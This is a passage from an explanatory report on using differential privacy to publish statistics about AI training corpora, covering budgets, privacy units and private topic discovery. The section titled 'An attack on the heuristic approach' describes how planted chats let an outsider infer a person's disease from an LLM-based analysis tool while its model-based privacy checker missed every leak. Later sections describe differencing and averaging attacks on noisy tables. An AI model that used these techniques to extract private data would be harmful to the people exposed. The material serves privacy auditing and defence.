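| Source types | 0.4 | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
| Dates | 0.2 | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Topics | 0.6 | 10,000 tokens | about 16,700 tokens |
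| Named domains | 0.4 | 1 person in 1 domain | 2.5 people |

The tables describe the same people, so their epsilons add up to 2. Topics get the largest share because they include many small categories, which noise distorts most. Dates get the smallest because most of the text falls into a few years, whose counts are large. Another developer could reasonably split the budget differently. With any split of the same total, someone who starts with even odds that a particular person's writing is in the corpus can be at most 88% sure after reading all five tables, apart from the tiny chance that δ allows.

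The developer then draws the noise, adds it to the capped totals and converts the results into percentages. The conversion is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The random numbers and the exact totals both have to stay secret. Anyone who had the random numbers could subtract the noise, and the guarantee does not cover exact figures published elsewhere, such as the number of Finnish tokens in marketing material.

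### Deciding which domains to name

The list of languages is public knowledge, so the language table can have a row for Finnish even if the corpus contains no Finnish. Web domains are harder because if a woman's personal blog appears in the table, readers learn that her writing is in the corpus, however noisy the number beside it.

Partition selection is a private way to decide which categories a release may name. *DP-SIPS* (2023) explains that the common methods compute a count for each category, add noise to it, and publish only the categories whose noisy count passes a threshold. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the counts.

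The threshold has to be high enough that noise alone almost never lifts a one-person domain above it. A blog with one author has a count of 1. The probability that Laplace noise raises this count above a threshold T is

½ × exp(−ε(T − 1))

Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for T gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.4 and δ = 10^-10, the logarithm is 22.3 and T is about 57 people. The one-author blog then has one chance in 10 billion of appearing in the table. A domain with 40 people has a chance of about 0.06%, and one with 70 people has a chance of 99.7%.

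The other four tables in the example use only ε, so the domain table can use the whole δ. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses threshold methods in a similar way, as ordinary noise combined with a small chance that the output exposes someone. A cautious developer could reduce that chance by lowering δ a hundredfold, to 10^-12, which would raise the threshold only to about 68 people.

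With a cap of one domain per person, someone who edits Wikipedia and posts on a small forum may count only towards Wikipedia, and the forum may miss the threshold as a result. Raising the cap to ten would require noise ten times as large, and any of the ten domains could reveal that the person is in the data, so the threshold would rise to about 617 people.

More efficient counting can recover some of the lost categories. Chen, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting*, tested this on web pages from Common Crawl, treating each page as a unit and each distinct word as a category. In the basic method, each page divides a limited amount of weight equally among its words, so very common words collect far more than they need to pass the threshold. Their method moves most of the excess to rarer words without weakening the privacy guarantee.

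The dataset had 2.9 billion pages and 1.8 billion distinct words. At ε = 1, with at most 100 words counted per page, the basic method released 15.7 million words and the best version of the new method released 29.4 million. All the methods that could run on many machines at once finished within four hours, so partition selection seems practical for a very large corpus. However, the tests used δ = 10^-5, and a procedure could meet that standard while exposing an average of 29,000 of the 2.9 billion pages. Chen and colleagues chose the value to match earlier research and note that real deployments usually set δ lower, which would release fewer words.

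An auditor would want a count beside each category name. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) points out that its optimal algorithm cannot publish the counts along with the names. Adding Laplace noise with the extreme values cut off produces both in one step, and it names nearly as many categories as the optimal algorithm in most of the settings that earlier researchers studied.

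### Topics that nobody listed in advance

A fixed list of topics omits any that the people who wrote it did not think of. Language models can instead read the text and propose topics, but the topic names might reveal something private. Developers have built several systems to deal with this problem, mostly to study chatbot conversations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presented the tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot Claude. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Google researchers responded with two differentially private alternatives, Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and Calliope (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026).

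| Step | Clio | Urania | Calliope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading each chat | A model writes a summary and tries to leave out personal details | A model writes a summary | A model writes a summary and five keywords |
| Forming groups | Ordinary clustering puts similar summaries together | Clustering with added noise | A model proposes topics from common keywords and sorts the summaries into them |
| Removing rare material | Drops clusters with too few chats or users | Drops clusters whose noisy size is too small | Drops keywords whose noisy count is too small |
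| Naming groups | A model reads a sample of summaries | A model sees only keywords with high noisy counts | The topics already have names |
| Last check | Another model rates the privacy of each description | Not needed for the guarantee | Not needed for the guarantee |
| Formal guarantee | None | Differential privacy for each chat | Differential privacy for each document |

Clio's safeguards are heuristic, meaning there are good reasons to expect them to work but no proof that they do. Liu and colleagues object that the safeguards depend on how well a model follows instructions, such as leaving out names, and that a future model may follow them differently. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees are hard to give for a system that produces rich written descriptions.

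Urania avoids this by restricting the input to the model that writes the descriptions. For each chat in a sample from a cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and passes only the most common ones to the model that writes the description. Whatever either model outputs, one chat can change only a few noisy counts. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes and keywords. The developer can take the keyword list from public data or build it from the chats using partition selection, which uses more of the privacy budget.

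The weak point is the clustering. Urania represents each chat as a long list of numbers and groups chats whose numbers are close together, and noise can easily spoil those groups when ε is small. Calliope avoids clustering and works with words throughout:

1. A language model writes a short summary and five keywords for each document.
2. Partition selection removes the rare keywords, as it did with the domains.
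3. The model receives the remaining keywords, with their noisy frequencies, and proposes a set of topics.
4. The model reads each summary and assigns it to one of the topics.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 within each topic to find subtopics.

The model names the topics in step 3 without being given any individual document. The assignments in step 4 have to stay private, but the developer can publish the noisy size of each topic. Each level of subtopics uses more of the privacy budget. Topics on the same level can share an epsilon because each document belongs to only one of them.

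If ε is so small that no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage because the topics become coarser instead of incoherent. An auditor might see it as a problem because a sensible-looking list could reflect very little of the corpus. Publishing the surviving keywords would help readers judge whether the topics came from the corpus, without using any more of the privacy budget.

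#### How well Calliope works and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues tested the systems on six public datasets, including film reviews, Reuters news articles, banking questions and more than a million short requests in 52 languages. They ran Calliope and Urania at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, with δ = 10^-6, and repeated each configuration ten times.

In one test, a judge saw several summaries from one group and one from another, and had to pick the one that did not belong. The two private systems, Calliope and Urania, did about equally well. Calliope did much better in another test, where the judge had to match a set of summaries with the right description. People and language models also preferred Calliope in side-by-side comparisons. At small values of ε, Urania could not produce a reasonable number of groups or describe them well.

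Urania had an advantage in the comparison. Its stated ε applied separately to the clustering and to the keywords, so its total was twice the stated value, while Calliope's stated ε covered everything. Eight of Calliope's authors had also worked on Urania, so they presumably knew how to run it properly.

Calliope costs more than Urania because a model has to process each document several times. It used 2.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. For the million short requests, Calliope cost about $175 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model, compared with $40 for Urania.

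These amounts are small, but they would be far larger for a pre-training corpus. Calliope used about 1,200 tokens per film review. At that rate, the 2.9 billion Common Crawl pages in the partition selection experiment would take more than 3 trillion tokens and cost very roughly $1 million. A random sample of 10 million pages would cost about $3,500 and would probably be enough to find the main topics.

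#### What would change for a pre-training corpus

A developer would also have to write and test new instructions for the model. Both Google systems were designed for chats, and Calliope was tested mainly on short texts. Calliope prompts the model for "the user's intent", which makes little sense for an encyclopedia article or a page of software code.

Long documents are also a problem, because five keywords may describe a banking question well but cannot describe a 900-page history book. The developer could divide the book into chapters, but one document would then contribute many sets of keywords, so the developer would have to cap the sets counted per document or add more noise.

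Calliope protects one document at a time, so the guarantee would cover less than it does in the worked release. Cohen and colleagues describe protection for a whole person as a stronger standard that needs more experiments. Copies on the web further weaken a person's protection. If a hundred sites repost the same private letter, a rare name in it may pass the keyword threshold even though only one person is involved.

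Calliope's proof treats the naming of topics as post-processing, which must not use the raw data again. If the model that names the topics was trained on the corpus, some of what it learned from the raw data could end up in a topic name. The developer would need a model trained on other data. Such a model may be hard to find because most models learn from the same public web.

### An attack on the heuristic approach

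Clio's safeguards are simpler than differential privacy and produce richer descriptions, but the best evidence against relying on them comes from *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Peter Kairouz also worked on Urania.

Researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset. The attacker was an outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, could add chats to the collection, and could read the published descriptions. The attacker tried to find out which of 47 diseases the person had mentioned.

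In one version of the attack, the attacker answered only when confident. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker answered in 65% of cases and was right 98.4% of the time. When Clio ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the instructions, the attacker answered in 17% of cases and was always right. An educated guess without Clio's output was right about 22% of the time.

The attack worked much less often as the number of chats grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could answer in 26% of cases with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Those answers were always correct, so a large dataset protected most targets but not the few for whom the attacker could still get an answer.

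Across the four families of models, the attack exposed a disease in 163 descriptions. Clio's last safeguard, the model that checks each description, flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, often because they contained no names or addresses.

Urania resisted the attack better. The attacker's answers were right between 15% and 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the model, and between 58% and 100% of the time at ε = 50. The formal guarantee provides almost no protection at these values, so the noise evidently gave some protection beyond what the theorem requires. Annamalai and colleagues add that Urania's summaries lose a lot of useful detail.

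Some evidence supports simple safeguards. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and similar strings in 3,000 invented conversations. Summaries that quoted the conversations leaked the strings in 50 of 52 clusters. A minimum cluster size of 25 and software that removed personal details reduced the leaks to zero. However, nobody was attacking the system, and Mehta had told the software to look for strings like the planted ones. The result suggests that simple safeguards can prevent accidental leaks, which is much easier than stopping a determined attacker.

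#### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice. The company said it was looking at better filters and at restricting access to the tool.

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a pilot programme in which outside researchers designed studies of Claude conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). It commissioned a group at Imperial College London to audit the privacy of the published data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the auditors had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Although Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, it plans to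 raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

Anthropic also argues that planting chats is impractical because an attacker would not know the sampling dates or the research question in advance. The planted chats would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of conversations, form a cluster, and get past automated and human review. The company calls this "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward".

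Annamalai and colleagues are not persuaded, because outside researchers or people they know may learn a study's design in advance, and malicious users already send Claude very large numbers of messages. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems most likely today.

Anthropic's argument seems reasonable for the pilot, because each study sampled about 250,000 conversations, more than in the largest test of the attack, and staff read every description. But the argument relies on predictions about what attackers can and will do, as did the US Census Bureau's old method of swapping. The appendix also describes a form of differencing. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or organisation.

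A training corpus is probably easier to tamper with than chatbot records, since anyone can publish web pages for a crawler to find. Differential privacy holds up well against such tampering, because it limits what the statistics reveal about a person even to an attacker who wrote everything except that person's data. Someone could get a one-author blog into the domain table by posting comments there under 60 fake names. But the blog would then be almost as likely to appear without its author's writing in the corpus, so the table would still reveal very little about her.

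### Who should set epsilon, and what should they disclose?

There is no formula for the right ε. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis that draws on work at a large technology company, describes choosing the parameters and privacy unit as a practical challenge and offers only partial answers. Early researchers suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and at most about 1.1. According to Vassilvitskii and colleagues, values from 1 to 10 are typical in industry.

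The 2020 US census used a higher privacy budget, equivalent to ε = 17.14, for data about people in the tables that states use to draw voting districts. At that value, one person's answers could in theory make some output 28 million times more likely. Yet for the most exposed people, the reconstruction attack did little better than guesswork against the Census Bureau's method, so a high ε does not prove that a release is dangerous.

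The Bureau chose its own privacy budget after publishing trial versions and hearing from people who use the data. An AI developer could do the same, but it has a conflict of interest. A high ε makes the figures more accurate but gives less protection to the people in the corpus, who have no say in the choice. A developer that would prefer to disclose nothing could set a very low ε and publish noise, citing privacy as the reason. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office, advised by data protection authorities, would be better placed to set a range for ε, and developers could explain their choice within it.

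The NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues help readers to judge such a choice. NIST says it wrote them partly because the field lacks standards, which leaves buyers with no consistent way to assess a software vendor's promise that re-identification is impossible. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the pyramid at the centre of the draft, with epsilon (ε) at the top, the correctness of the algorithms in the middle, and data collection and security at the base. A small ε gives little protection if the layers below it fail.

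The middle layer can fail even in published research. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that found an error in the proof of a partition selection algorithm from 2020. The agent constructed a counterexample with three items, and further tests showed that the software did not provide the privacy its designers had claimed. A developer should therefore use well-tested public software and let other people examine its code.

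NIST warns that differential privacy does not necessarily protect the stored data if someone hacks the server. The example release may even increase this risk, because the developer needs an index linking people to their documents in order to count by person. That index would be more sensitive than the scattered web pages used to build it.

No current law tells AI developers what to disclose about a differentially private release, but a reader could not assess the guarantee without at least the following:

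- the privacy unit, and how the developer decided which documents belong to which unit;
- the contribution caps;
- the ε and δ for each table and in total;
- the type of noise, the threshold for naming domains, and the software;
- the classifier, and how often its labels are wrong;
- the stages of training that the figures cover;
- all earlier releases that used the same people's data, with the running total of ε.

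Publishing these settings does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the developer chose them without looking at the private data.

### What happens when there are ten models

The last item on the list matters because developers release new models often and reuse much of the same data. Suppose a company publishes the five tables for each of ten models, and a woman's blog is in every corpus. Under the basic composition rule, ten releases at ε = 2 add up to ε = 20, and δ rises to 10^-9.

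After one release, someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that her writing was in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 7 in a million. After ten releases, the limit is 99.8%. The tighter composition rules help very little here, because they work best for many releases that each have a small ε. A company with two new models a year would reach ten releases in five years.

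One solution is to set a budget for the whole series. To keep the total ε at 2, each of the ten releases would get 0.2 and need ten times as much noise. The domain table would have an ε of 0.04, and its threshold would rise from 57 people to about 560, even if δ stayed the same for each release.

The company could instead publish new tables only for data it has added since the last model. If the privacy unit were a document, each document would appear in just one release and the total privacy loss would stay at 2. This works less well if the unit is a person, since someone who writes every year would be in every release. Reprinting old figures adds no privacy loss.

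The composition rule also applies across companies. Many developers use Common Crawl, so the same blog may be in ten companies' corpora. If each company publishes tables at ε = 2, the woman's total is again 20, although each company can truthfully report a budget of 2. Tracking the total would require developers to coordinate, probably through a regulator.

### Private synthetic text

A developer could also release artificial documents that resemble the corpus. If it creates them with differential privacy, auditors can count whatever they like in them without using more of the privacy budget, because the counts are post-processing. Auditors would not have to agree on the tables in advance.

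Vassilvitskii and colleagues describe several methods. In most cases, they recommend fine-tuning a language model on the private text, while limiting the effect of each example and adding noise to every training step, and then using the model to write new documents. Another method, private evolution, starts with artificial texts. The developer counts how many private documents most resemble each artificial text, and a language model writes variations on the texts with the highest counts. This suits small datasets and low values of ε. A developer that needs only a few examples can instead add noise as the model chooses each word, although each word uses more of the privacy budget.

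Auditors would have to interpret such text carefully, because some of its features come from the model that wrote it. A shortage of female doctors in the synthetic documents, for example, might come from the model and not the corpus. The model must not have trained on the private corpus beforehand, for the same reason as in Calliope. When everyone can specify the question in advance, such as what share of the corpus is in Finnish, a noisy count answers it directly and is much easier to interpret.

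## Who or what is protected when the data is web text?

The worked release gave every person the same protection, however much they had written. This requires the developer to know who wrote each piece of text, which a web crawl rarely shows. Some pages have a byline, but many have only a username or no name, and one forum page can contain text by a hundred people.

A developer that can't identify people has to choose a privacy unit other than the person, and the stated epsilon (ε) then applies only to that unit. If the unit is a document, someone who wrote forty of them gets a much weaker guarantee, and someone other people wrote about may get hardly any.

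### Five possible units

Each row in a hospital database is usually a patient, so the unit to protect is obvious, but text has no such rows. In *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022) ask whether the "database" is a collection of documents, each belonging to a person, or a single document made up of words. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes that a training corpus might be one very long sequence of text, which a developer could protect at the level of the sentence, paragraph, document or user.

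| Privacy unit | What the guarantee hides | Can a developer identify it in a web crawl? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | A passage of fixed length, such as 1,024 tokens (about 750 English words) | Always, because the developer cuts the text itself |
| Document | One web page, email or file | Usually, though a page can have many authors and an article can appear at several addresses |
| Domain | Everything on one website | Yes, from the web address |
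| Account | Everything posted under one username on one site | Only where the page shows who wrote what |
| Person | Everything one person wrote, on any site | Rarely |

Some researchers protect even smaller units, such as single words or sentences. *Synopsis* (2025), which describes a system for finding trends in private messages, rejects this approach because it still reveals a lot about each message. If a woman mentions her illness in four sentences of a post, hiding any one of them leaves the other three. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) reports machine translation experiments in which protecting single sentences was weaker than protecting whole conversations.

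The choice of unit can determine whether a release names someone's website. In the worked release, a domain needed about 57 people to pass the threshold for the domain table. With documents as the unit and the same settings, the domain would need about 57 documents, so a one-author blog with 200 posts would almost certainly appear by name.

Using the domain as the unit would protect that blog as a whole, but domains vary enormously in size. With a cap of 10,000 tokens per domain, Wikipedia would count for no more than a personal blog, and the language table would be a poor guide to the text the model learned from. With a cap of a billion tokens and ε = 0.4, the noise would have a scale of 2.5 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, but it is 2.5 times the total for a language with a billion. The work of someone who writes on six websites would also still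 be split across six units.

Protecting each account works well for chatbot conversations, because the company knows which account each one came from. It works less well on the open web, where one person may have several usernames. To protect each person, a developer would have to link names, usernames and email addresses across millions of sites and tell apart people with the same name.

A developer can protect different units in different parts of its corpus, such as accounts in its chat data and documents in its web crawl, as long as it says which guarantee applies to which part. That seems more honest than reporting a single epsilon for "the data".

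### A person who appears in 200 documents

Suppose a developer publishes counts at ε = 0.1 per document, which is strict by industry standards. For a person who appears in 200 documents, the group privacy rule multiplies ε by 200, giving a bound of ε = 20. Some outputs could then be up to about 485 million times more likely with that person's documents included than without them.

The table shows how sure an attacker could become that the person's documents are in the corpus.

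| Documents | Total epsilon | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 in a million |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 148 in a million |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 99.8% |

According to *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025), the figures in the 50% column are also the highest possible success rates for membership inference (working out whether particular data was in a dataset).

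These are limits, and the actual risk depends on where the 200 documents fall. At ε = 0.1, the noise on each count has a scale of 10. If all the documents fall under one small topic, they move its count by 200. An attacker who knows the rest of the corpus can work out the count with and without them, choose whichever is closer to the published figure, and be wrong about twice in 100,000 tries. If the documents fall under 200 different topics, each count moves by only 1. The bound is still 20, but the figures would typically change the attacker's odds by a factor of about three.

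The allowance delta (δ) grows even faster. Under the simplest conversion rule, a δ of one in 10 billion per document can become 0.46 for 200 documents, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee.

People also differ widely in how much they write. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of text records per sender in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The median was 2, the mean 13.2 and the maximum 5,049. At ε = 0.1 per record, half the senders would have a total ε of 0.2 or less, while the most prolific would have about 505.

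Chua and colleagues dealt with this by capping the number of records per sender at 2, 5 or 10. A cap of 10 discards 99.8% of the top sender's records but gives everyone the same guarantee. The cap works because emails identify their senders. A developer with a web crawl usually can't apply one, or even find out how many documents the most prolific author wrote. It could reduce ε to 0.005 per document, which would give someone with 200 documents a total of 1, but someone with 5,000 would still have a total of 25. The developer can promise only the ε per document, because nobody knows how many documents each person has in the crawl.

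### What removing duplicates repairs

Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, which strengthens the privacy guarantee for text that appears on many sites. If a hundred sites repost a private letter and the guarantee is ε = 0.1 per document, the bound for the letter is ε = 10. Removing all but one copy lowers this to 0.1.

Software that looks for matching pages can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a quotation inside a longer article. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) tracked 13 secrets in the Enron emails and 52 in a second dataset. After deduplication, every secret still appeared in more than one sample. Emails are especially difficult because they often quote earlier messages, which puts one person's words in text that someone else sent.

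Deduplication can also weaken the stated guarantee if the developer ignores it when calculating sensitivity. Suppose the same article appears on sites A and B, and the software keeps the copy on A. If that copy were missing from the raw crawl, the software would keep the one on B. Removing one document therefore changes two rows in a table of document counts by domain, so the table needs twice as much noise. Near-duplicates can have a larger effect, because one page might resemble fifty others that do not resemble each other, and removing it could bring all fifty back.

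The developer can avoid this problem by defining the corpus as what remains after deduplication. The guarantee then does not cover the effect of adding or removing a page in the original crawl. This limit may be acceptable, but readers need to know about it.

### Google's choice for VaultGemma

Google faced the same choice of unit when it trained VaultGemma, a small language model with 1 billion parameters. Google used differential privacy throughout pre-training, so the guarantee covers the finished model rather than a table of statistics. The training data came from the mixture of 13 trillion tokens that Google had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. That mixture included web pages, code and scientific articles.

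*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2.0 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10. Google made these sequences by splitting long documents and packing short ones together. A 10,000-token article fills about ten sequences. The basic group privacy rule multiplies ε by the number of sequences, so the bound on ε for the whole article is about 20.

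Google also sampled some documents more than once to give better sources more weight. It drew most of them fewer than three times, but could draw some up to seven times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For a passage that appears seven times, the bound is ε = 14, which would let an attacker's suspicion rise from one in a million to about 55%. More careful accounting might lower these totals, but the reported ε of 2.0 does not cover a whole document.

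VaultGemma's δ should also be far smaller than one divided by the number of units. Cutting 13 trillion tokens into sequences of 1,024 gives about 13 billion units, and δ is slightly more than one divided by that number. A δ of this size doesn't rule out training that exposes whole sequences, though nothing suggests that VaultGemma's training does.

In a Google Research post, Sinha and McKenna (2025), two of the model's developers, write that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in just one sequence, but can generally provide it if many sequences contain relevant information. They call the sequence a natural unit to protect for this data mixture, and say that protecting whole users would be better where developers can clearly match data to users.

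The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or close matches. This is encouraging, but the test detects only copied wording, so it can't show what the model has learned about a person described in different words across many pages.

### Alice's divorce

Even a developer that could identify every author would still face a problem, because people write about each other. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce in a separate conversation.

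If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, the data still contains Bob's question about custody, which hints at her divorce, and his message telling Charlie about it. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob leaves the message to Charlie, which is in a conversation Alice never joined. Searching for her name may not find that message either, since Bob could have written "she's getting a divorce".

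User-level differential privacy limits the effect of everything one user wrote. It covers Alice's own messages but not Bob's, even if Bob writes about her. Brown and colleagues conclude that private information in language has no clear boundaries, so no choice of unit will reliably contain it. A table of patients is different because a diagnosis usually appears only in the patient's own record.

They also reject the idea that a secret matters less once many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published. Their emails were highly sensitive throughout. If each journalist's emails had a guarantee of ε = 1, the bound for the secret they shared would be about ε = 300. Removing duplicates would not help much, because the journalists discussed one subject in many different messages.

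Brown and colleagues would ideally want "secret-level" privacy, which would limit how much the output could change if a whole secret, such as a person's divorce, were added or removed everywhere it appears. To provide this, a developer would need to know where each secret begins and ends, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it doesn't require that knowledge.

#### Is a limited guarantee still worth having?

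Brown and colleagues accept that even a limited guarantee leaves an individual better off than training the same model without differential privacy. Differential privacy protects people as much as withholding their own data would, and the actual leakage is often smaller than the proven bound. It also suits data such as search histories, where a person's secrets may appear only in their own records.

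They mainly object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", especially if companies use the label to justify collecting new kinds of personal text. This objection seems right. Alice benefits when a developer adds noise to figures it would have published anyway, but she may be worse off if the promise of noise persuades her friends to hand over their messages.

The argument is also weaker for simple statistics than for language models. A model can generate a sentence about Alice's divorce, but a table of the languages in the data can't reveal it. The risk is greater when a release includes synthetic documents or keywords taken from the text. If enough people discuss Alice by name, her name could pass the threshold for releasing a keyword even though she wrote nothing.

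#### Moving the unit closer to the secret

Some researchers have tried to protect the sensitive parts of a text directly. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, use a rule that marks certain tokens as private and add noise only where those tokens affect training. In a test on Wikipedia articles, they marked every digit as private. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 61 without privacy protection, 306 with ordinary differential privacy and 160 with their method. Both private versions had an epsilon of about 4.9.

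This is a large improvement, but it protects only the secrets that the rule detects. A phone number is easier to detect than a divorce, and Bob's question about custody contains neither a digit nor the word "divorce". A more sophisticated rule could mark whole sentences, but it could still miss some secrets.

*User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (2022) comes closer to Alice's case. It aims to protect both the people who supply text and the sensitive entities in it, so a person could have some protection in messages that other people wrote. A developer would still have to recognise that "she" means Alice. Work since Brown and colleagues' paper has offered better choices of unit, but developers still have to decide where the unit's boundary lies.

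### When one record affects many others

Bob wrote about the divorce because Alice told him about it. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala examined this kind of dependence between records in their 2011 paper, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Machanavajjhala (2012) explained the argument in a lecture with the same title.

"No Free Lunch in Data Privacy" proves that no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what an attacker knows. A useful release must let readers tell some datasets apart, such as a corpus with few medical pages and one with many. Without such assumptions, we can't rule out that a person's secret determines which of those datasets exists. An attacker who knew about that connection could then learn the secret from the release.

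In one of Machanavajjhala's examples, an attacker wants to know whether Alice and Bob are friends on a social network and sees a noisy count of the friendships between their two communities. An early friendship between them may have led to many others. If the attacker knows how the network grows, the counts expected with and without that friendship may be so far apart that the noise can't hide whether Alice and Bob are friends.

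Document-level noise could fail to hide a fact about a person when that fact affects many web documents. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a woman started an online protest about a clinic. If she did, her post led to 5,000 replies and articles that would otherwise be almost entirely absent. A published count of documents about the protest would make the answer obvious even with noise of scale 10, although removing her own post would change the count by only 1.

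The usual answer is that differential privacy limits the effect of a person's own data. It compares the real corpus with one that lacks her post but still contains all 5,000 responses. The earlier limits on an attacker's beliefs rely on the same comparison, so they do not cover an attacker who thinks the other documents would also have been different without her post.

Critics and defenders mostly agree about the mathematics. Swanberg and colleagues say that the standard guarantee "inherently breaks down" when records are correlated, because one person's information can have a larger effect than the method was designed to hide. Brown and colleagues point out that the formal guarantee still holds however the data are related, but question what it means for people's privacy. Machanavajjhala describes differential privacy as protection against attackers who believe that each person's data is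 independent of everyone else's.

Without such an assumption, a guarantee would be useless for statistics because it would have to make any two corpora almost indistinguishable, even if every document in one were about cancer and none in the other were. For a count over a billion documents, the noise would have to be on the order of a billion.

A developer can partly account for related records by treating a group of them as one unit, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework lets a developer specify which secrets to protect and which kinds of dependence between records to account for. That might work for a well-understood dataset, but nobody can list all the ways in which one web page influences the content of another.

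The usual answer seems adequate for public web pages, because noise in a table can't hide a protest that anyone can find with a search engine. It is less convincing for chatbot conversations, where outsiders can't see the other records and the published count may be their only evidence.

#### Exact totals can cancel the noise

Machanavajjhala's other example is more practical. Suppose a developer publishes a noisy table of documents by language and source type, having already published exact totals for each language and each source type. The true counts might be:

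| | News | Forums | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Finnish | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Exact total | 4 | 10 | 14 |

An attacker can estimate the number of Finnish forum pages from its noisy count. Subtracting the noisy count of Finnish news from 10 gives a second estimate, and subtracting the noisy count of Maltese forums from 10 gives a third. The exact totals also imply that there are six more Finnish forum pages than Maltese news pages, so adding six to the noisy count of Maltese news gives a fourth. Averaging all four estimates cuts the typical error in half. Larger tables provide more estimates, so the attacker can eventually recover the counts with high precision.

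The developer can prevent this by adding noise to the totals too, or by not publishing exact totals for data the guarantee is meant to cover.

### Does public text need protection?

Much of a training corpus comes from pages that anyone can read, so a developer could reasonably ask why it needs to add noise. Many researchers treat web data as public. They train a model on it without differential privacy, then fine-tune the model on sensitive data with differential privacy. The guarantee then covers only the sensitive data.

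Training first on web data without differential privacy can greatly improve a private model's accuracy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, compare results on a standard image-recognition test. A model trained from scratch with differential privacy was right about 39% of the time at ε = 8. A model that first learned from 4 billion web images without that protection, and was then trained with differential privacy, reached 86.8% at the much stricter ε = 1.

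But Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such a model private, because people often publish information for a limited purpose. A man they call Peter W. put his phone number in a report to the government, and the language model GPT-2 memorized the number and could complete it when prompted. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 with a very strict epsilon, the model might still reveal Peter's number. The company could nevertheless truthfully say that the guarantee had held, because it covers only the fine-tuning data, which did not include the number.

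Other people never chose to publish their data. GPT-2's training data included a log of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political and social topics, and the participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. In another case, a GitHub user reportedly uploaded the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet by mistake. The coding assistant Copilot memorised it, and someone else withdrew the money.

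Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm of the original publication by spreading the information much further and into new settings. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one place, which is harmful even if every detail was already public. They call this a subjective moral argument and do not claim that it settles the legal question. Brown and colleagues distinguish text that is publicly accessible from text that its author intended for the public, and conclude that developers should train only on the second kind.

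These arguments are persuasive for models that can repeat a phone number, but weaker for broad statistics. Anyone can download Common Crawl and count its Finnish pages exactly, so a similar count from a developer would hardly add to the risk for any Finnish writer. The developer may want to hide which pages it selected, but that is mainly a trade secret concern.

Narrow categories need more care because a classifier might label a personal blog as being about addiction or debt, and a table listing sensitive topics by domain would make that label easy to find. Some pages in the corpus may also have disappeared from the web since the crawl, perhaps because their authors regretted them.

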